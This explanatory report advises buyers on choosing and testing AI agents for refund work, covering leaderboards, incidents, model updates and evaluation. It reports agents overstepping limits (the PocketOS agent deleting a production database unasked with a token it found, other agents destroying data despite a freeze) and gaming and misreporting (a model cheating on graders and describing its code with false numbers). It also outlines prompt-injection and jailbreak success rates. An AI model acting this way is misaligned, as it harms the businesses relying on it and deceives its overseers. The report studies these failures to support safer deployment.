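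Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was also easy to miss. When peralice first read the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look showed that Fable had described its solution with numbers that didn't match its code. Fable also cheated on a separate programming task with known scoring flaws. In peralice's view, it still lies and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

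Nobody has published a good estimate of how much test recognition changes the public cheating rates. If some models recognise tests more often than others, test recognition could change the models' ranking as well as their scores. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, but a model could still detect that a scenario looks artificial.

### Resistance to attack

A refund agent also has to withstand deliberate attacks, because some of the strangers who message it will try to get money they aren't owed. One method is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in something it reads, such as an email or a web page.

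Models rank very differently on this test than on cheating. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest, ahead of many models that cheat less. At the other extreme, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a failure rate of 94.3% when attackers had 15 attempts.

Even resistance to attack varies with the kind of attack. Gray Swan also tests whether people can talk a model into helping with chemical or biological weapons. Attackers broke through Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards on 5.7% of single attempts in the chemical test and 6.2% in the biological one. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the rates were 1.4% and 2.9%. These figures alone would favor Astra, but they have little to do with refunds.

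No current model seems to be immune to attack. In spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025) and AISI ran a month-long public contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models misbehave. About 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. According to The Decoder, every system violated its own security rules at some point, including through illegal financial transactions and access to private data. Those models are now old, but attacks also succeeded in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, where the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

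A rate of 0.3% sounds safe, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, an attacker who tries a hundred times has a 26% chance of getting through at least once, while at 11.4% per attempt, fifteen tries give an 84% chance. Real attackers may do better than this because they learn from their failures. As with pass^k, the agent has to behave correctly every time, and a small difference in its average rate can greatly change the chance that it does. A shop that lets its agent pay strangers should therefore give more weight to resistance to prompt injection than to a few points on a general index, and limit how many times the same customer can try.

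## When has following rankings caused harm?

It is not known whether following a ranking caused the harm in the best-known agent failures. Several involved highly regarded models, but it is unclear why the buyers chose them or whether another model would have done better. There is firmer evidence that new models can fail at tasks that older ones handled, and that strong models tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

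### What would count as proof

To blame a ranking for a loss, somebody has to show three things:

1. The rank influenced the choice. Without it, the buyer would probably have picked a different agent.
2. The choice caused the loss. The agent's own behaviour did the damage, not a fault that would have hit any agent, such as a payment company's outage.
3. A feasible alternative would have done better. It must have been on sale at the time, at a price the buyer could pay.

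After a single accident, nobody can observe what a different agent would have done. Repeated tests can fill some of this gap. If the chosen agent causes this kind of loss in a share a of attempts, and the alternative does so in a smaller share b, the chance that the choice made the difference is at least

1 − b/a

Suppose the shop's agent pays the wrong person in 4 of every 1,000 refunds, and the runner-up does so in 1 of every 1,000. After a wrong payment, there is at least a 75% chance that the runner-up would have avoided it. If the runner-up's error rate is the same or higher, the test gives no reason to blame the choice of agent.

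### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database these companies depend on in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a popular programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, which developers use to try out changes, when it found that a login credential didn't match. According to Crane, this is what followed:

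1. The agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
2. It looked for an API token, a key that lets software give Railway commands, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted deletions.
3. It sent a single deletion request, which Railway's system carried out without asking for confirmation.
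4. The volume held the live data, and its backups went with it. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It also listed the safety instructions it had broken. Models don't reliably report what they have done, so this account is weak evidence, although it fits the sequence of events.

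The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Euronews (2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours.

Railway later recovered all of the data, according to the company's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "significant data loss" without mentioning the recovery, so people who rely on that incident database may overestimate the damage.

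### Was the model's reputation to blame?

To head off the objection that he should have used a better model, Crane stressed that PocketOS was running "the best model the industry sells". But he didn't mention a leaderboard, so PocketOS may have chosen the model for its general reputation for quality rather than its rank.

That reputation had some basis. In *Vibe Check* on 5 February, Shipper and Parrott (2026) called Opus 4.6 the best AI coder they had tested, but warned that it sometimes made changes the user didn't expect. A buyer who remembered only the verdict would have missed the warning, which was more relevant. Cursor's page for the model also describes it as sometimes overconfident when it has little context, though Cursor may have added this after the incident.

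Several other things had to go wrong before the agent could do so much damage. Abdelwahab says the token had access to the whole account, even though Railway offered narrower levels of access. He concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API, which would have protected PocketOS whichever model it used.

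In *Bad Vibes*, a scathing reply to Crane, José Goudet Alvim (2026) puts most of the blame on PocketOS. He asks why the agent could read the file containing the token and why the company had no backup outside Railway. He also predicted, wrongly, that the data was gone for good. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, reported that Crane told critics he hadn't given the agent access and that it had found it. This is a poor defence, because an agent that can read a token can use it. But Crane is right that a token for managing web domains should not be able to delete a database.

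The case doesn't show that a lower-ranked model would have been safer, because Crane reports no trial of another model on the same job. A weaker model might have failed to find the token and asked for help. It might also have done something worse, since more accurate agents generally break fewer rules.

PocketOS treated the model's capability as a safeguard. It had also written safety rules for the agent, but the model could ignore those instructions. Crane concluded that such instructions can't be the only layer of protection. Limits that other software enforces, such as permissions that widen in stages, don't depend on the model's judgement.

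### Other incidents

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit wiped a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the user, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on all changes. Lemkin was testing Replit's whole platform, and the article doesn't link the loss to a ranking.

A year later, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). Backups saved only part of the data. Opus 5 held the top two places on an Artificial Analysis comparison that month, so this incident has the clearest connection to a leaderboard. But we can't tell from the model's rank why the developer chose it. Antipov presents the incident as a lesson in the danger of unrestricted permissions.

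Similar reports have continued. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. In November, an agent asked to renumber pages deleted a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Herb Sutter writes in *Poll* that he regularly hears about "top-shelf" agents from various vendors that deleted production data or acted after being told not to. These are second-hand accounts, and Sutter does not name the companies.

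Reports of accidents can't show that leading agents are more dangerous, because leading agents get more work and more authority. If a top-ranked agent does ten times as many risky jobs as a lower-ranked one and fails at half the rate, it will cause five times as many accidents.

The opposite bias is that ordinary losses rarely become news. If the shop's agent gets 3% more refunds wrong than the runner-up would have, the shop may never find out. A company that replaced its agent would provide better evidence than another deletion story, if it had recorded why it chose the first agent and then ran the replacement on the same cases. Few companies have a reason to publish such a comparison. Public evidence is thin, and probably would be even if the harm were common.

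### When a better model breaks what worked

A company that replaces its model whenever a new one takes the lead can lose something even if the new model really is better. Suppose the shop has 1,000 past refund cases. The old model gets 800 right and the new one 850:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 740 | 60 |
| Old model wrong | 110 | 90 |

The 60 cases that only the old model got right are negative flips, and they make up 7.5% of the 800 cases that used to work. You can't tell how many negative flips there are from the totals alone, because totals of 800 and 850 are consistent with any number from 0 to 150.

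The switch fixes 110 cases and breaks 60, so it does net harm if a newly broken case is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a newly fixed one is helpful, which could easily be true. If the shop knew which cases the old model got wrong, a clerk was already handling them, and each fix saves only the clerk's time. Nobody checks the 60 newly broken cases any more, so customers are the first to find the errors.

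Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates of small open-weight models. Average accuracy rose in every update, by 4 to 29 percentage points, but there were also negative flips, tasks that the old model solved and the new one failed. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, the old models solved between 43 and 125, and their replacements failed 10 to 17 of those, or at least 8%. In one example from the paper, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor chose the howler monkey.

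The old model's confidence can help buyers predict which cases will break, but not on every task. Negative flips on multiple-choice questions were more common where the old model had been unsure of its answer, but on HumanEval its confidence predicted them little better than chance. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. In the three examples they highlight, the better warning signal caught 29% to 40% of the flips, but only one example showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. In the other two, the old model corrected some cases but got roughly as many wrong that the new model had got right.

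Updates of commercial models can break working cases too. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive versions of several models grade how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. They kept the instructions the same and counted a grade as correct if it matched a human's. These are some of the results with the simpler of their two sets of instructions:

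| Update | Change in accuracy on the two test sets (points) | Newly wrong grades, as a share of all grades | As a share of the old model's correct grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | −20.2 and −21.6 | 28.0% | 46–50% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | −15.4 and −10.7 | 22.6% | 38–39% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | +13.0 and +16.9 | 6.7% | 28–29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 | +7.3 and +3.1 | 5.7% | 10–12% |
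| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 | +1.6 and −0.4 | 2.3% | 4–5% |

Yu and colleagues describe the figures in the third column as shares of the old model's correct grades, but the figures match the accuracy results only if they are shares of all grades. Losing 28% of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades would have lowered accuracy by at most 17 points, but accuracy fell by more than 20. The last column therefore converts the figures to shares of the old model's correct grades. Llama 3.1 was far more accurate than Llama 3 but still got wrong more than a quarter of what Llama 3 had got right.

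The instructions mattered as much as the model. With more detailed instructions, which break each judgement into a list of questions, GPT-5 Mini was more accurate than GPT-4o Mini on both test sets. A company that had tuned its instructions to the old model could therefore see a large drop in accuracy where another company saw a small gain. But the detailed instructions also created problems. In 18% of the failures that Yu and colleagues classified for Gemini Flash, the new model's written reasoning was sound but its final grade contradicted it.

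Neither study tested agents, and human graders can reasonably disagree by one grade. Yu and colleagues found that Gemini's overall accuracy hardly changed when they repeated a run, but individual grades could still have changed in both directions. Chance is a bigger problem with agents. If an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on each case, then on average 16% of all cases will pass a first test and fail a second, even though the agent hasn't changed. The shop should subtract this background rate before it blames an update.

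Switching models carries another risk when an agent keeps notes between jobs, because the new model may not make good use of the old one's notes. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends testing a new model on the existing notes before switching.

Negative flips are cases the old model handled but the new one gets wrong. They come closer to meeting the standard of proof than the deletion stories because the company was already running a feasible alternative that worked. But the studies don't show that companies switch models because of a ranking, and some teams protect themselves by keeping the old model running alongside the new one.

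### When every company's agent makes the same mistake

If many companies use the same leaderboard to choose the same model, they are all exposed to the same errors. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised this problem, known as algorithmic monoculture, in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker but can leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because its failures are correlated.

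A small invented example shows how this can happen. Two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is strong. A coin toss decides which firm picks first. A firm's own recruiter puts the strong candidate at the top of the list 60% of the time. A scoring rule that both firms can buy does so 70% of the time. When either gets the top place wrong, the rest of the order is random. A firm's chance of hiring the strong candidate is then:

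| | Other firm uses its own recruiter | Other firm uses the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 44.0% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the shared rule | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the rule, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each has a 42.5% chance, compared with 44% if both had kept their recruiters. The rule is more accurate, but the firm that picks second gets no fresh opinion, so it has to choose from the same list even if the rule put the wrong person first.

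Shops that process refunds don't compete for one candidate, so sharing a model mainly affects when their agents fail. Suppose 100 shops each have a 2% chance of a serious agent failure in a given week. On average, two shops fail per week, whether or not they use the same model. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more shops fail in the same week is less than 1 in 10,000. If the shops share a model and the same trigger causes every failure, there is a 2% chance that all 100 fail at once. For example, a message that tricks one agent into paying a stranger could trick the others the same afternoon.

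A single shop faces the same 2% risk whether or not the other shops use the same model, so their choices alone give it little reason to avoid a popular one. The extra risk from sharing a model falls on others, such as a payment company or insurer that serves all 100 shops.

### Do different models fail on the same cases?

Companies don't all use the same model, and OpenRouter's traffic has spread across more models since early 2025. How much this protects them depends on whether different models make different mistakes.

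Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used data from two leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both got wrong. Among 71 models on HELM, Stanford University's leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where the questions had more options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

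Accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. According to Kim and colleagues' regression on the HELM data, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both were wrong. A company that replaces the top-ranked model with the second-ranked one may therefore gain less variety than it expects.

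*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. But even excellent forecasters would show some correlation on this measure. If two of them independently give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both miss by 90 percentage points in the same direction. Some of the answers may also have leaked into the models' training data.

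*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects more broadly that the amount of monoculture researchers find depends on what they compare it with. Suppose two agents each get 80% of cases right. If their errors are unrelated, they fail together on 4% of cases. Now suppose both always get the easy half of the cases right, and each has a 60% chance of getting each hard case right. Each still averages 80%, but they now fail together on 8% of cases, even though neither agent's result on a given case affects the other's.

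Kim and colleagues partly avoid this problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. Still, some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people might choose the same ones. The reason for the agreement hardly matters to a customer whom two shops wrongly refuse, but it does matter to a company that hopes to reduce shared failures by using several models, because a second model won't help much with cases that are hard for all of them.

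Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 firms. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if every firm had ranked applicants at random. The comparison with random ranking exaggerates the harm, because 20 careful recruiters would also agree on some unsuitable applicants. Kim and colleagues cite a theoretical reply by Peng and Garg, who argue that monoculture can even benefit applicants on average, because firms fill about as many jobs either way and applicants who get offers have more to choose from.

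The argument that monoculture causes harm is based on theory, test answers and simulations. It gives payment companies and regulators good reason to ask how many firms depend on one model, but it doesn't show that leaderboards have already caused a shared failure.

### Paying for a lead that may not exist

A company can also lose money by paying more for the top-ranked model. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6.1 Sol by three points on the Artificial Analysis index but cost $8.77 more per task. Suppose, for simplicity, that each point meant one more success in every 100 tasks. The company would then pay an extra $877 per 100 tasks for three more successes, or about $292 each. If the true lead is only one point, the $877 buys one extra success, and if the lead is due to chance, it buys none.

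A lead within the margin of error is still some evidence, though weak, that the leader is better, so a buyer may as well choose the leader if the prices are equal. A buyer overpays when the expected improvement is worth less than the difference in price. At $292 per avoided failure, the more expensive model could be a bargain for a law firm checking a large contract, but it would be a waste for the shop if a clerk can fix most failed refunds in ten minutes.

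Usage records and surveys suggest that many buyers avoid this mistake by choosing cheaper models for simple work. Paying for the most powerful model may well be worthwhile when an agent saves experts' time.

A newer model can cost more to use even when its list price is unchanged. Willison pointed out that Claude Sonnet 5 had the same regular price per token as Sonnet 4.6 but split the same text into about 30% more tokens. A company that compared only list prices would have missed that processing the same text cost about 30% more at regular prices, although an introductory discount offset the increase until 31 August.

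Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* quotes a rule of thumb from Schmidt, who works on Cursor, that you may not need to pay for Claude Fable 5 if you already have a good idea of the path from A to B. The advice is somewhat more credible because Anthropic would earn more if customers ignored it. The shop's policy already sets out the steps for most refunds, so the shop should need a good reason to pay for the top-ranked model.

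## When is it worth testing candidates yourself, and how is it done?

Testing is worth the money when a better choice would save more than the test costs. A shop with thousands of refunds a month can usually justify a test, while a shop with a few hundred usually can't. To run one, the buyer tries a few shortlisted agents on real past cases, checks what each one actually did, and then gives the winner authority in small steps.

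### What a test is worth

A test pays off only if it changes the choice. Suppose the shop would otherwise buy the top-ranked agent, and there is a 30% chance that a particular rival handles refunds better by 2 percentage points. This is a plausible figure, since a correlation of 0.53 on the shortlist means that the lower-ranked of two agents is better about 32% of the time. The shop processes 20,000 refunds a month, and each failure costs $15. A perfect test, which always found the better agent, would save on average

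0.30 × 0.02 × $15 × 240,000 refunds = $21,600 a year

That is well above the trial's $8,000 cost. With 500 refunds a month, the same trial would be worth only $540. It would break even at about 7,400 refunds a month.

Most of the $8,000 would pay for people's time. Ndzomga collected the costs of running one agent on seven benchmarks, and the median cost per benchmark ranged from $22 for 50 airline customer-service tasks to $276 for 300 web tasks. At the airline benchmark's $0.44 per task, running three candidates on 200 refund cases three times each would cost about $800. Collecting the cases and agreeing on the right answers would take much longer than running the agents.

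Real tests are less valuable than perfect ones because they sometimes pick the wrong agent. Suppose that in the other 70% of cases the leader is better by 2 points, and the shop buys whichever agent wins the test:

| How often the test picks the better agent | Value per year |
|---|---|
| 100% | $21,600 |
| 90% | $14,400 |
| 80% | $7,200 |
| 70% | $0 |

A test that is right 70% of the time adds nothing, because the leaderboard was already right that often. If two agents this close had different results on 18% of the tasks, a 200-task test would identify the better one only about 75% of the time, and reaching 90% would take about 740 tasks. The shop can get more out of a small test by switching only if the rival wins by about 2 points or more, but even then a 200-task test would be worth only about $6,000.

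Small tests are much better at finding large gaps. If either agent could be better by 6 points, 200 tasks would pick the right one about 98% of the time, and the test would be worth about $60,000 a year. Even neighbours on a leaderboard can be that far apart, because they can differ more on the buyer's task than on the benchmark. The shop can also reuse its test cases when the next model comes out, so it doesn't have to recover the whole cost from one decision.

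### When following the rank is reasonable

A buyer can reasonably skip the test if the work is small and easy to undo, the benchmark's tasks closely resemble that work, and the leader is clearly ahead. For example, an office might want an agent to tidy up 100 sets of meeting notes a month. Staff will notice most mistakes and can fix them in a minute. If several agents are practically tied, the office can choose the cheapest.

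The average cost of a failure can be misleading, though. If 10% of refunds fail at $15 each, failures cost $1.50 per refund. One $50,000 mistake in every 10,000 refunds would add another $5 per refund. A test of ordinary size would not reveal a risk that rare, so buyers who face one need to limit what the agent can do, whether or not they test it.

### Setting up the test

The most detailed public advice from a laboratory is Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which draws on the company's own products and its customers' experience. It is written mainly for teams that build agents, but a buyer can use most of it. A buyer's test could go like this:

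1. Choose three to five candidates from the top tier of a relevant leaderboard. It makes sense to include the leader of the benchmark closest to the job and at least one cheap model.

2. List the possible failures and what each would cost, before seeing any results. Suppose an unnecessary handover to a clerk costs the shop $4 and a payment to the wrong person costs $200. An agent that hands over 9% of cases and pays the wrong person in 1% costs $2.36 per refund. An agent that hands over 14% and never pays the wrong person costs $0.56, although it fails more often.

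3. Draw the tasks from real work. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures a great start for a team developing an agent. For a comparison with the current agent, however, a set made up of its own past failures would be unfair to it. The shop should take a random sample of ordinary refunds and add a separate set of rare but expensive cases. Some requests should have "refuse" or "ask a person" as the right answer, because an agent that approves everything would do well on a set of valid claims.

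4. Check the tasks. Two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an answer passes, and at least one known solution should pass the grading. If a strong agent fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is probably broken.

5. Set some tasks aside. The shop can adjust its instructions to each agent on the visible tasks, then use the hidden ones for the final comparison. Otherwise it could repeat on a small scale what developers do when they tune a model to a public benchmark.

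6. Use the scaffold, reasoning effort, host and limits that the agent will have in production, and start every attempt from a clean copy of the system. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the saved history of earlier attempts.

7. Run each task several times. Repeats let the shop calculate pass^k and see whether an agent treats the same request consistently.

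8. Grade the outcome, not what the agent claims. An agent may tell a customer that the money is on its way, but the payment records will show whether it sent the right amount to the right card.

Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of steps, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers didn't expect. Its example test for a refund agent still requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and to refund no more than $100. Both requirements are reasonable exceptions, because an agent that skips the identity check could still make the correct payment by luck.

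Deciding what counts as success can be difficult too. Claude Opus 4.5 once failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers the solution better for the customer, but an airline might well object to it. A shop should therefore decide before testing whether its agent may use loopholes in the refund policy.

Someone also has to read a sample of the runs before trusting the scores, because a faulty test can make a very capable model score badly. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. An Anthropic researcher found that the grading marked "96.12" wrong because the reference answer was "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%.

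### Which tasks tell candidates apart

If the shop wants to save money, it can drop tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails. Ndzomga recommends keeping those that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. If p is the chance of success on a task, the information it gives about an agent's ability is proportional to

p × (1 − p)

This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and only 0.09 at p = 0.9. On seven benchmarks, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and kept the ranking largely intact. The rule's worst rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.87, while a random selection of the same size could fall to 0.54. Choosing only the hardest tasks did worst on average, because you can't rank agents that fail every task.

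The rule needs results from about five to ten earlier agents, so it won't help with a first test. It is also designed only to rank agents, so the shop should keep its easy cases for checking that a new version hasn't broken anything. It should also keep its costly cases, no matter how many agents pass them.

### Reading the result

Suppose two agents attempt the same 200 refunds. Only agent A succeeds on 24 of them, and only agent B succeeds on 12. On the other 164, both succeed or both fail. A's success rate is higher than B's by (24 − 12)/200, or 6 percentage points.

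If the agents were equally good, each of the 36 refunds on which they differed would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 12, in either direction, would then be about 0.07 (the two-sided p-value). The formula for comparing agents task by task gives the lead a standard error of about 3 points, so A's true lead could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 12 points.

Many researchers would call this result not statistically significant, because 0.07 is above the usual cutoff of 0.05. But the shop still has to choose an agent. If it had no prior reason to prefer either one and thought large gaps as likely as small ones, there would be about a 98% chance that A is better. That chance would be lower if the shop had expected the agents to be close or had good evidence for B. A is the sensible choice if both agents are the same price, but if A costs much more, the shop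 may want to run more tasks first.

If the shop tries five agents, the best score will probably be too high because of the winner's curse. The shop should therefore run the top two again on the hidden tasks and use those results to estimate how well the winner will do.

A clean record on serious failures is less reassuring than it looks. If an agent causes no disasters in n independent trials, the highest rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

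1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Even if 200 trials produce no disasters, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At 20,000 refunds a month, that would be 300 disasters. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without one. Running 40 cases five times each doesn't count as 200 independent trials, because an agent that handles a case safely once is likely to do so again.

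### Checking an AI grader

Software can check a payment but can't easily judge whether a reply is clear or polite, so many teams use another AI model for that. Anthropic recommends grading each quality separately, letting the grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, and closely comparing its grades with those of human experts.

This comparison is necessary because a grader's errors don't simply cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, analyse graders that mark each answer right or wrong. If a grader accepts a share a of the good answers and rejects a share r of the bad ones, then

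raw score = a × true score + (1 − r) × (1 − true score)

With a = 0.9 and r = 0.7, an agent that is right 60% of the time scores 66%, while one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The grader shrinks a 30-point lead to 18 points. If people label some of the answers, the buyer can estimate a and r and reverse the calculation:

true score = (raw score + r − 1) / (a + r − 1)

Labelling can take a lot of work. In one example, Lee and colleagues need about 200 labelled answers to narrow the true score to a range of less than 10 points. But the raw score in that example is 30%, which is what this grader would give an agent that got everything wrong. For the agent that is right 60% of the time, their formula implies about 560 labelled answers, even with unlimited AI-graded ones.

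Comparing two agents is harder, because the grader may judge one of them more accurately than the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used AI graders to compare two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. These are the results for biology with Mistral Large as the grader:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) |
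|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 |
| Raw grades | −12.7 |
| Same correction for both models | −33.0 |
| Separate correction for each model | +14.9 |

The raw grades put the wrong model first, and applying the same correction to both models made the error worse. The grader was only slightly better than chance at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and considerably better with Qwen's. Correcting each model separately put the right model first but exaggerated its lead. On mathematics, where the two models were practically tied, the separate correction came within about a point of the truth.

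A buyer should therefore have people label a sample of each candidate's answers. The separate correction that worked best for Fiedler is, in its simplest form,

corrected score = people's score on the sample + (AI's score on all answers − AI's score on the sample)

If people pass 70% of a sample, and the AI passes 78% of that sample and 80% of all the answers, the corrected score is 72%. The full method gives the AI less weight when it agrees poorly with people. Fiedler tested small models. Newer graders may do better, but it would be risky to assume that they improve equally for every candidate.

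Some evaluators avoid the problem by using software to check an agent's actions. Patel and colleagues cite Gaia2, a benchmark that compares an agent's actions with steps written by people. On 450 runs labelled by people, 99% of the runs its checker accepted were correct, and it accepted 95% of the correct runs. If the shop needs an AI grader, it should avoid using one of the candidates, because models tend to give their own writing higher scores.

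### Shadow runs and limited release

A shadow run can show how an agent handles new requests, which past cases can't. The agent receives real inputs, but nobody acts on its outputs. For example, clerks continue to process every refund while the agent records what it would have done. The clerks shouldn't see the agent's decision before making their own, because it may influence them.

A shadow run provides many independent cases with little effort. The shop processes about 4,600 refunds a week, so if a week passes without a serious error, the rate is probably below about 0.07%. Software can pick out the refunds on which the agent and the clerk disagree. People only need to review those and a small sample of the agreements, since the clerk will sometimes be wrong. The agent must not have access to the real payment system during the run, or a mistaken command could still send money.

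A shadow run can't show how customers respond to the agent, because they never see its replies. That takes a limited release, in which the agent serves a small share of customers or staff. GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot, runs more than 4,000 automated tests on a new model and switches some of its employees to it before a wider release. It tests all major changes to Copilot this way, including those unrelated to the model.

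The shop could also assign customers at random to two agents and compare the results. If one agent fails on 10% of refunds and the other on 8%, the test needs about 3,200 refunds per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The large shop would have enough in ten days, but the one with 500 refunds a month would need more than a year.

### Widening permissions step by step

Since no affordable test can rule out a rare disaster, the agent should start with little authority and earn more. The shop might use these stages:

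1. The agent drafts a decision, and a clerk approves every payment.
2. The agent pays refunds of up to $20 on its own. A clerk handles the rest.
3. The limit rises to $100 after 3,000 refunds without a payment to the wrong person.
4. The agent handles larger refunds, but a clerk still approves unusual ones, such as a payment to a new card.

The limits have to be in the payment software, because an agent can ignore its instructions. They also cap the damage when the true failure rate is unknown. If the agent paid the wrong person in 1.5% of 20,000 monthly refunds, the loss would be at most $6,000 a month with a limit of $20 per refund, and at most $30,000 with a limit of $100.

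Good performance at one stage is only partial evidence about the next. Larger refunds may involve more complicated orders and will attract more determined fraud. The shop should test the agent on cases from the next stage before raising the limit, and lower the limit if serious errors appear.

### Testing again after a change

The shop needs to repeat the test when it changes the model, host, reasoning effort, instructions or refund policy. Anthropic distinguishes between capability tests and regression tests. A capability test contains tasks that are still difficult for the agent, and is useful for comparing candidates. A regression test contains tasks the agent already handles, so it should pass nearly all of them, and a drop in the pass rate is a sign of negative flips.

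Tasks can move from the first kind to the second as agents improve. When every candidate passes, the test no longer helps the shop choose between them. Tests can also miss improvements. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests asked for code in a single attempt and missed the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo then built a new test for agents, which gave it a clearer picture.

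Hidden tasks also become less useful over time. If the shop adjusts its instructions after every test, it will gradually tune them to those tasks, even if no model has trained on the tasks. Adding a few dozen recent refunds each month would keep some of the tasks new and reflect changes in what customers ask for.

### AlphaEval

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, built a benchmark of this kind from the real requirements of seven companies. It has 94 tasks in six fields. Building it involved four stages:

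1. The researchers looked for companies that had real tasks, would share anonymised data, and could help define a good result. Most used AI agents in their core business.
2. They spent about a month with each company, meeting at least weekly. One partner in clinical research first described its task as converting Word documents to a data format. The meetings revealed that an agent would also have to work out the phases of a trial, extract rules, match form fields and check constraints.
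3. The companies turned each requirement into a package containing the instructions, input files and grading program. They deliberately left some of the original vagueness in the instructions.
4. The researchers and companies ran agents on the tasks and revised them, usually three or four times. Several companies raised their standards along the way as agents improved.

Some of the right answers come from actual business decisions. In one recruitment task, an agent picks six of 24 applicants for an internship, and its score depends on how well its picks match the applicants the company interviewed.

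Lu and colleagues tested six models in four commercial scaffolds. They ran 14 of the 24 possible combinations, choosing the ones in common use and leaving out others to save money. The average scores out of 100 were:

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.4 | 53.5 | 61.3 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.5 | 47.6 | 54.9 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.8 | – | 49.9 | – |
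| GLM-5 | 48.7 | 49.9 | – | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.9 | 43.1 | – | – |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.9 | – | – | – |

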